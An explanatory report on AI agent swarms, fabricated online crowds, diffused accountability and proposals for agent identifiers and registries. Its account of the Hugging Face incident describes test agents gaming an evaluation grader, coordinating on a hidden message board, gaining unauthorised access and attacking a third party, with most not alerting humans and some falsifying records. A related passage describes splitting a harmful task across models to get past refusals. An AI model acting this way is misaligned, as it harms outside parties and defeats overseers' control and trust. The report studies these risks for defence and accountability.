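Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond, but they also cite some existing practices. For instance, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

Campaigns in 2026 have used AI to create false supporters. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who supported Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reports that several accounts had more than 35,000 followers and that none of the accounts the Times reviewed had an AI label. Experts could not tell whether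 the accounts came from a commercial content farm, a foreign government or an experiment, and the accounts may not all have had the same creator.

Two other campaigns have a clearer origin. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts before the US midterm elections. Some of the videos showed AI-made versions of Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* describes Matryoshka, an operation that used fabricated videos and two sets of X accounts to target the Swedish elections. German authorities also found it active before state elections, where it made false allegations against little-known local politicians.

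These cases show that fabricated support is common and that AI makes the content easier to produce. But inflated view counts and sets of fake accounts are older methods, and neither requires agents that remember, adapt and coordinate on their own.

### Doubts about the effect on opinion

Renée DiResta, who has investigated many influence campaigns, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". A campaign with 200,000 fake accounts may have had almost no audience. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

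*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on unusually good data, provided by Facebook's owner, Meta, on what users saw. The 49 networks studied reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of its active US adult users. But among participants who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up only 0.3% of their political content views on average. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, largely because genuine users reshared their posts.

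The study measured exposure rather than changes of opinion, and it covered only networks that Meta had caught. It also predates today's language models. More recent figures still suggest that most fake accounts attract little attention. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the firm Two Six Technologies found a typical fake account got one response for every 3 to 50 posts. But an average of about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year got 17 to 22 responses per post.

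Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour and slow trial and error held earlier campaigns back, and that AI removes both limits. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some experimental support. Researchers placed AI agents among people who were developing shared conventions and found that the agents could change how those conventions emerged. When the agents were a small share of the group, they sped up agreement without redirecting it. Changing a convention in an experiment is probably much easier than changing someone's politics, and the experiment did not reproduce the separate communities and opinion leaders of a real social network.

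It is also unclear whether a crowd of sources persuades better than one persistent source. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that AI agents picked up wording from their feeds, but that spreading the same amount of exposure over many sources had no reliable advantage. People may respond differently from AI agents.

So far, there is only weak evidence that swarms will change many people's political opinions. The danger to ratings, polls and markets is easier to show, because false identities can alter a count without persuading anyone.

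### What the Moltbook numbers mean

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and soon claimed more than 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that the site had left its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 human owners were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents an owner could register or check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

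The average is misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had used an agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were part of the 1.5 million, everyone else averaged about 29 agents each. Most registered agents were also inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000, or 12%, posted or commented during its study period.

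Reid and colleagues cite the 17,000 figure as evidence of identity fabrication. It proves that the number of registered agents was almost useless for estimating the number of independent participants, but not that the typical owner was trying to deceive anyone, since Moltbook allowed people to run several agents. There could also be fewer than 17,000 people, because one person can open several owner accounts.

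Wiz could count the owners only because Moltbook's database recorded them. Those records gave the site a partial answer to Douceur's problem, but it did not use them in its headline figure.

Some owners used their agents to pose as a crowd. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, about 32% of the total, almost all on a single day. They usually commented on new posts within minutes, which made their comments more prominent. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

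### How investigators find coordinated accounts

The timing of their comments exposed the four accounts. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script was posting from each account in turn. Comparing the text would not have revealed them, because their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but acknowledges that the varied text could also mean there were several operators.

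*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of one actor posing as many: identical posts, activity at the same times, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 Moltbook agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. In the largest case, 136 names together posted 2,411 copies of the same instruction to create a cryptocurrency token. A careful operator could avoid all of these signs by giving each agent its own name, wording and schedule, so the study may have found mainly careless operators.

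Searching harder for fake accounts also catches more innocent people. Suppose 2% of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts. It flags 18,000 fake accounts and 9,800 genuine ones, so about 35% of the flagged accounts are genuine. Real protest movements make detection harder, because their supporters also post similar messages at the same time.

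Platforms still miss a lot of far cruder activity. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement for their own test posts and identified 30,011 fake accounts that supplied it. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of them, up from 13% in the 2024 test. TikTok had removed only 4%. VKontakte had removed 96% but left the accounts' fake engagement in place, so many people still seemed to have engaged with the posts.

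### What Schroeder and colleagues propose

The *Science* article argues that defences should aim to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, because none is expected to stop every swarm.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring with public audits | Platforms look for accounts that act together more than chance would explain | Swarms can learn to imitate real movements |
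| "AI shields" | Users see labels on posts that probably come from a swarm and can hide them | Swarms can file false reports against opponents |
| Simulated swarms | Researchers test detectors on AI agents in an artificial social network | Real attackers may behave differently |
| Defensive agents | Clearly labelled AI agents answer a campaign that investigators have verified | Governments could use them against critics |
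| Stronger proof of origin | Accounts pass cryptographic checks or pay small fees, but can still post anonymously | Many people lack identity documents, and attackers can hijack verified accounts |
| Less profit from manipulation | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content and discount fake engagement in rankings | Governments that run swarms may not need the revenue |
| An "AI Influence Observatory" | Researchers, charities and international bodies share evidence and publish verified incidents | It depends on regulators to act on its findings |

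Schroeder and colleagues also want AI companies to test how persuasive their models are, and platforms to disclose when they flag accounts for coordination. They doubt voluntary measures would be enough, because fake accounts can increase the engagement figures that earn platforms money. They suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse to comply. But they admit that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to stop it.

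The article rejects the idea of fighting malicious swarms with well-meaning ones. Outrage and fear often spread better online than careful argument, and an honest campaign could not use false identities to compete.

Stronger proof of origin comes closest to solving Douceur's problem, because it requires an authority to vouch for each name or makes each name take resources to create. It could include credentials showing that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who. Monitoring relies on inferring from behaviour that several accounts share an owner, which will become harder as agents get better at behaving like different people.

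## Harm divided among many agents

A fabricated crowd has one owner, so finding that owner identifies the culprit. But when a group of agents causes harm together, each may have done only a small part of it, and perhaps no agent or owner intended the result.

A harmful job can be split into pieces and given to different AI models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with two language models. One was highly capable but refused dangerous requests, while the other was weaker but had fewer limits. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time when asked to write code with a security hole. When the researchers gave each model the parts it was able and willing to do, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A vendor that checked just the capable model's work might have seen only harmless requests.

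In that experiment, the people dividing the work knew what it was for, but when agents delegate repeatedly, perhaps nobody does. Suppose a company tells its agent to find new customers. The agent buys a list of contacts from a second agent, which asks a third to fill in missing phone numbers, and the third copies them from a stolen database. The company only wanted sales, and neither of the first two agents knew where the numbers came from. A person who received an unwanted call would have to trace it back through two hand-offs to find the agent that used stolen data. If each hand-off has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, an investigator can follow a chain of two 81% of the time, but a chain of six only 53%.

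Sometimes every agent contributes equally to a harm and no single one makes a difference. Suppose a website crashes when it receives more than 1,000 requests a second, and 1,200 agents with different owners each send one. The site would still have crashed without one of them, so each owner can truthfully say that their agent made no difference. Each owner's share of the harm may also be too small to pursue. If the crash cost $600,000, each share is $500, which is probably less than the cost of finding that owner.

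Hammond and colleagues call this problem accountability diffusion. They compare it to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to step in when others could.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together. In one of the report's experiments, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an emergency vehicle came up behind them, the American-trained driver was supposed to move right and the Indian-trained driver left. They blocked the vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the training. Each followed the convention it had learned, so neither was obviously at fault. If each car had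 carried an identifier showing which convention it followed, the other could have adjusted.

Reid and colleagues point out that nobody vouches for unfamiliar agents in open environments, so an agent cannot tell miscoordination from hostility. They recommend trusting no one by default, and cite research in which one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Their recommendation is sensible given that evidence, but it also means turning away honest strangers.

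Hammond and colleagues say that conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Their example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose a town has 100 restaurants with 20 tables each. If 20 people use such assistants, the assistants will book all 2,000 tables, although their users need only 20. Each restaurant sees one ordinary booking per customer. The restaurants could discover the problem by comparing their lists, but only if each assistant gave the same name everywhere.

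Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms someone outside the group. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting software in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across markets with competitors. This pattern suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut one another, possibly without their owners asking them to. Petrol stations have known addresses and owners, but Reid and colleagues warn that apparent rivals online could be a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. A regulator that saw their prices rise together could not tell whether several owners were colluding or one was setting every price.

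### Overloaded services

Agents can exhaust a shared resource even when none of them has that goal. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The most advanced of the 15 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

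On July 4, 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test sent so much traffic to an internal service for distributing software that it stopped working, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same login for this service, so the login alone could not show which agent had made a request. Over the next two days, the company removed the shared login from new runs.

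If a service can tell its users apart, it can slow down the heaviest ones. Otherwise, it may have to limit everyone, including people who did nothing wrong. Separate logins would help only if agents could not get new ones at will.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Four days after the outage, agents on OpenAI's computers began the collaboration that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, so this was collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it.

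OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the way the instructions require, so many of the agents were given an impossible task and not told so. Some looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service.

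Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, date the first message on the main board, a request for help, to the evening of July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

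The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by a shortcut. They hoped to learn more about this grader from data held by Hugging Face. But OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had.

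### Who did what

The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and took the name PHASEONE[big]. The brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI withheld. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research.

PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed work on, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received an assignment traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Yet it was not a main coordinator of the attack. PHASEONE10841 had asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, agent 38148c found some, and JAN183411 became one of the coordinators. Hundreds of other agents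 took on parts of the work.

It would be hard to blame any one of these agents. The agent that asked for the login details did not find them, and most of the agents that used the access had not helped to obtain it. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, but only 25 had a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour as a reason for joining. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, removing the agents that gave orders would still have left most of the others with a reason to join.

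The names made this division of labour possible. The investigators counted 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, and found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. Some agents also adopted signatures, but these could prove only that two messages came from whoever had claimed a name. Nothing tied the names to anything outside the board, so they did not help Hugging Face, which needed to know whose agents they were.

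The agents also had rules for making decisions. An agent could call for a "HOLD" on an action or veto another agent's plan. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. This kind of rule lets an agent act with the apparent consent of a group that may not have read the message.

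Penalizing individual agents might not have deterred them. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run this way, but others urged it on, and it concluded that its own chances of success were probably close to zero anyway. The threat of a failed test would have little effect on an agent that had already accepted failure for the group's benefit.

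### Why nobody raised the alarm

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and no evidence that any of them alerted anyone human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few instead reported the misconduct on the message board, to the agents responsible for it.

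The presence of others seems to have made it easier for agents to continue the attack. One acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the bystander effect, although the agents may also have been following their training. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests.

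Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. On June 27, security staff investigated an alert and found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on July 4, the company found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It fixed the flaw they had used and restarted its security tests on July 7. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered. It accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

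The knowledge needed to stop the agents was also divided among people. Giving agents a way to report misconduct would help only if the recipient could recognise the report's importance and had the authority to stop the test.

### How reliable the investigation is

The investigators had unusually good access, but they worked under several limits. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13, and their remit did not include earlier message boards or a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the research model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

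They also had more evidence than they could read, including about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, though that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and may have lied without their detecting it. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents.

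Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The broad outline of events is secure because messages, transcripts and the damage at Hugging Face all support it. The finding that no agent alerted a human is less certain, since a single report would disprove it and could be missing from the records or have been overlooked in the search. The investigators add that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stand by their conclusions.

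### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face could see what the intruders were doing but not who was behind them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and named no company. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the firm did not know at that point which model the agents used, or even whether a vendor hosted it or someone had downloaded it.

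| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without naming a company |
| 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

While investigating its own problem, OpenAI found login details for Hugging Face and contacted the firm so that it could replace them. Hugging Face was investigating the attack, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents were probably behind it. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without needing to know who owned the agents, but that knowledge was necessary to find out why the attack had happened and who should answer for it.

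Each company still had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in detail, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with the short summary OpenAI had published by late July.

Attribution took a week after the attack ended, even though some important conditions were favourable. The agents ran on one company's computers, and that company kept records, investigated and told the victim what it had found. A criminal owner would have had no reason to tell the victim. If the agents had belonged to 20 owners who used several vendors, each vendor would have had a fragment of the evidence and might not have recognised it as part of an attack.

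The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves and cause serious harm without any human intending it, and that the victim may be unable to tell whose agents they are. However, a responsible party existed, and California has since sued it, so this was not a swarm that nobody could hold to account. The incident also doesn't show how ordinary agents behave, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products.

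### Crime by agents that must pay their way

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were rogue but not sovereign. They did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them by switching off its own machines. He expects sovereign agents to appear eventually.

Ball expects many of these agents to look for freelance work online to pay for their computing, where competition among them would push pay down until it barely covered their running costs. Crime can pay better, so he guesses that many would turn to it. They might steal money, break into companies or search public data for secrets they could use against people.

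Crime could become more common in such a population even if no agent changed its behaviour. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 self-funding agents commit fraud and the rest do honest work. Honest work does not quite cover its costs, so the number of honest agents falls by 10% a month. The fraudsters earn enough to fund new copies, so their number grows by 10% a month. After a year, there would be about 268 honest agents and 157 fraudsters, raising the fraudulent share from 5% to 37%.

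Dividing the work could also hide these crimes. In a blackmail scheme, one agent could search public records, a second write to the victim and a third collect the money, each using a different vendor's model. The searches would look like research to the first vendor, and the victim would see only the message. The separate records would reveal little until an investigator knew that the three agents belonged together.

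The prediction may be too pessimistic. Competition could reduce the profits from crime just as it reduces freelance pay, and potential victims will have AI to defend them. Ball is highly uncertain about how much crime to expect, and thinks there may be few such agents if supporting themselves proves unprofitable. He also opposes banning all of them, because an agent that cannot earn money legally has a stronger reason to turn to crime.

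## Identifiers, registries and limits on unidentified agents

Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. If the agents' requests had carried an identifier that led back to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had proposed such identifiers two years earlier.

Chan and colleagues compare an ID for an AI system to the tail number on an aircraft, which refers to one particular plane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance and accident records. The ID would consist of a unique string of characters, called the identifier, and facts linked to it, called attributes. They suggest that the company running the system should link the identifier to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that the system created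 or that created it.

In their plan, the identifier refers to an instance, which is roughly one user's continuous session with an AI. Half of the identifier is the same for every copy of the system, and the other half is unique to the session. The unique half matters because two copies of one model may behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

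Suppose someone tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts several others, through different vendors, to make the calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from those agents to the one that started them, then get a warrant for its vendor's records of who was using that agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably do this already by tracing network addresses, so IDs might only save time here, though that would still help investigators with more cases than they can handle.

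Owners can break the links between agents fairly easily. If someone copies an agent's notes by hand into a new session, the vendor will see two unrelated sessions. An owner can also combine models from two vendors in their own software, and neither vendor will know that the combined agent exists.

### What the identifier refers to

Other schemes identify the model, the company that runs the agent or the principal. Each gives an investigator different information.

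| What the identifier refers to | What a reliable check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model the agent runs on | Which of the model's many copies acted |
| Instance | Whether two actions came from the same session | Who started the session, unless the vendor reveals it |
| Company running the agent | Whose systems sent the request | Which customer was using the agent |
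| Principal | Who should answer for the agent | Whether the principal allowed this action |

It is hard to verify reliably which model an agent is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an owner could register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one. They propose including a hash of the model in the ID, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. Since an agent could report the old hash while running the new model, they would also compare its behaviour with what the declared model should produce. This might expose a crude replacement, but a careful attacker could have the new model behave normally until the fraud.

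A different problem with instance identifiers is that many agents exist only briefly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that software increasingly creates, copies and destroys agents for single tasks. Permanent credentials are impractical for such agents, so they need temporary ones. A temporary credential can show where a request came from, but any reputation has to belong to the company or the principal.

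Identifying the principal in every request would threaten people's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could connect this agent's activity with that of the person's other agents, they could learn far more about the person than they do from ordinary web browsing. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted it.

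An identifier may show only that some AI agent took part in an activity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contrasts this with registration, which ties the agent to a legal person who must answer for it. The European Union requires providers to register certain categories of AI systems, but most agents probably fall outside them.

### How a website checks a signature

An identifier is useful only if other agents cannot copy it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way to prevent copying on the web. The two engineers, from Cloudflare and Google, wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone can use the public key to check those signatures. If an agent wants to read a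 page on a shop's website, the process works like this:

1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address that it controls.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
3. The agent sends the shop the request, the signature and the web address of the public key.
4. The shop downloads the public key and checks the signature. It saves a copy of the key for later requests.
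5. If the signature is valid, the shop can treat the web address as the agent's identifier, and allow, slow down or block requests from it.

Someone who intercepts an agent's signed request may be able to reuse the signature at the same shop until the signature expires. The agent can limit the damage by also signing the address of the exact page it wants, so that the signature works only for that page.

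Stealing the private key is more serious, because the thief can sign anything with it. The operator can remove the matching public key from its web address, but shops that saved a copy will keep accepting it until they next download the list of keys. Meunier and Major's protocol has no faster way to revoke a key. In their example, a website may keep its copy for a day. At ten requests a second, a thief could send 864,000 requests in that time, all of which would appear to come from the operator.

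Chan and colleagues worry that innocent people could then get the blame and lack the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They conclude that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

A central registry can revoke credentials much faster. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) includes the code for one. Each agent's record contains hashes of its capabilities and of the policies that apply to it, as well as the credential's issuer, expiry date and status. A check succeeds only if the credential is active, has not expired and came from an issuer on the registry's approved list. Once an issuer suspends or revokes a credential, the next check fails.

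This speed gives the people who run the registry a lot of power. An issuer can cut an agent off from every service that consults the registry, and whoever controls the list of approved issuers can disable all of an issuer's agents by removing that issuer. A government could use this power against a critic, or a company against a competitor. Several registries would reduce the danger, but an agent that one registry expelled for fraud could then apply to another. A single registry would at least need a fair way for owners to appeal.

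### Standards work in late 2026

Meunier and Major's protocol became an official working document of an IETF group in September 2026, though it is still a draft. They designed it for honest operators that want websites to recognise them, and they state that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one web address and setting up another. Friedman and Resnick found the same weakness in pseudonyms that are easy to replace. The protocol also gives websites no way to warn one another about an agent, so it lacks the gossip that Wolitzky found large populations need.

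A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a "card" that lists an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. This could help with honest mistakes. If a price-monitoring agent's card listed one request a second and a shop received 500 a second, the shop would know that something had gone wrong and whom to contact.

Other IETF participants are working on how to trace a task that passes through several agents. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on the problem. The IETF declined in July, but Flanagan reports that a session on AUDIT took place at a later meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) is meant to let investigators reconstruct every step and hand-off from the user's intention to the final action.

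Vint Cerf, who co-designed the basic protocol that connects the internet's networks, became an adviser to Innovation Labs in July, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). The company's system, DNSid, would tie each agent's identity to an existing domain name, and the company has submitted the design to the IETF. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and would presumably profit if agents' owners needed more domain names. A domain gives an agent a stable name, but domains are cheap enough that a fraudster could use a new one for each fraud.

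Governments want agent identifiers too. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called in August for a common identity system covering AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He said the government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies, and his office planned to start testing tools that autumn. Identifying agents is easier for an intelligence agency than on the open web, because the agency decides who can connect to its networks. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents, as Casper and Mindermann note.

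In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International AI Safety Report's second update that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Companies have since made the technology more widely available. Casper and Mindermann describe a Google Cloud service that ties each agent's credentials to a particular computing environment, so that stolen credentials do not work elsewhere. But far more requests arrive unsigned than signed, and website operators learn nothing about the unsigned ones from the signed ones. Meunier and Major caution that an unsigned request is not evidence of bad intent, or even of automation.

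### Refusing to deal with unidentified agents

Harmful agents have little reason to identify themselves voluntarily, so other people have to put unidentified agents at a disadvantage. In his WIRED essay, Brin proposes refusing to do business with AIs that cannot prove who they are.

Brin doubts that a code would be enough proof, because some future AI will learn to forge it. He thinks recording the codes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, is secure only according to theories that AIs might surpass. Instead, he would require powerful AIs to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory if they want to be trusted. He compares the kernel to the driver's licence in a person's wallet. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rival AIs could query the kernel before dealing with it. Weaker AIs would need a stronger one with a kernel to vouch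 for them. An AI that lost its kernel, for instance through a court case, would have to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself or become an outlaw.

A court could seize a kernel kept in a known place, so the AI would have something to lose. But the AI could confirm its identity through the kernel while unacknowledged copies misbehaved on its behalf. Somebody would also have to inspect the hardware, or one owner could create a thousand kernels and present them as independent AIs. And the owner of the computer could disown the AI at any time, which would give large hosting companies much of the power that Brin wants to keep from his "castles".

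Brin expects businesses' refusal to deal with unidentified agents to spread faster than legislation because each business can decide for itself. This is plausible when the business bears the cost of a bad agent. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders from unidentified agents, earns $5 on each honest order and loses $200 on each fraudulent one. If 10 orders are fraudulent, the shop earns $4,950 and loses $2,000, so it should serve all of them.

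Now suppose some other shops start asking for identification, and 800 of the honest agents get it. The 200 orders that still come from unidentified agents include the same 10 frauds. The honest orders among them earn the shop only $950, while the frauds still cost it $2,000, so it should refuse unidentified orders too. Refusing them encourages more honest owners to get identifiers, which makes unidentified orders even riskier for any shop that still accepts them.

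The incentives are different when someone else bears the cost. A company that rents out servers earns the same fee whether its customer runs a shop or a scam, and the scam's victims bear the loss. If 99 of 100 such companies refuse unidentified agents, the remaining one gets all of those agents' business and can charge more. An agent needs only one host, so the 99 refusals achieve very little. By contrast, an agent trying to take money from a particular bank has to deal with that bank, which can protect its customers without anyone else's cooperation.

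Refusing unidentified agents can also become common practice if a few gatekeepers support it. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the system that lets a browser confirm a website's address and encrypt the connection. It became standard without a central authority enforcing it, partly because popular browsers warned people about sites that did not use it. Payment networks and companies that filter traffic for many websites could put similar pressure on agents. They could also set conditions that favour their own agents, so wider use of identifiers might reduce competition.

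Arbel and colleagues think market pressure will not be enough. They want the law to require agents to present credentials for significant transactions and businesses to check those credentials. A business could then no longer gain an advantage by skipping the checks, unless it operated from a country without such a law.

People could get around even a strict ID requirement. An identified agent could buy something for an unidentified one, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Owners might hesitate to lend out an ID that could acquire a bad record, but Chan and colleagues think it would be hard to stop people from passing on what they had bought.

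Refusing agents without IDs also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no vendor to issue an ID, and could be locked out of services or forced to become a vendor's customer. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get the certificates that HTTPS requires. That would help hobbyists, but a service that gives IDs to anyone who asks would also give them to criminals. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they can make.

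Some groups prefer to exclude agents altogether. The *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, record that a W3C group was enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list so that every message would come from an individual. The same meeting included a demonstration of a new identity system for AI agents.

### One request through the "Know Your Agent" checks

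A business that knows which company runs an agent still has to decide whether to do what the agent asks. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, proposes three checks for any request with serious consequences. Suppose Nadia asks her agent to find a cheaper electricity tariff and allows it to switch her by Friday if her current supplier's exit fee is no more than £50. On Wednesday the agent finds a better tariff from the same supplier and asks to switch her to it.

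1. The supplier asks who sent the request. It checks the digital signature of the company that runs the agent, and the signature is valid.
2. The supplier asks what Nadia allowed. Her permission covers a change of tariff, the fee is £30, and the permission has neither expired nor been cancelled.
3. The supplier applies its own limits. The new tariff would commit Nadia for two years, so the supplier contacts her directly to ask whether she is sure. She says yes.

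The supplier switches the tariff and sends Nadia a receipt, so she can see what the agent did in her name and challenge it. If any check had failed, the supplier would have refused and explained why.

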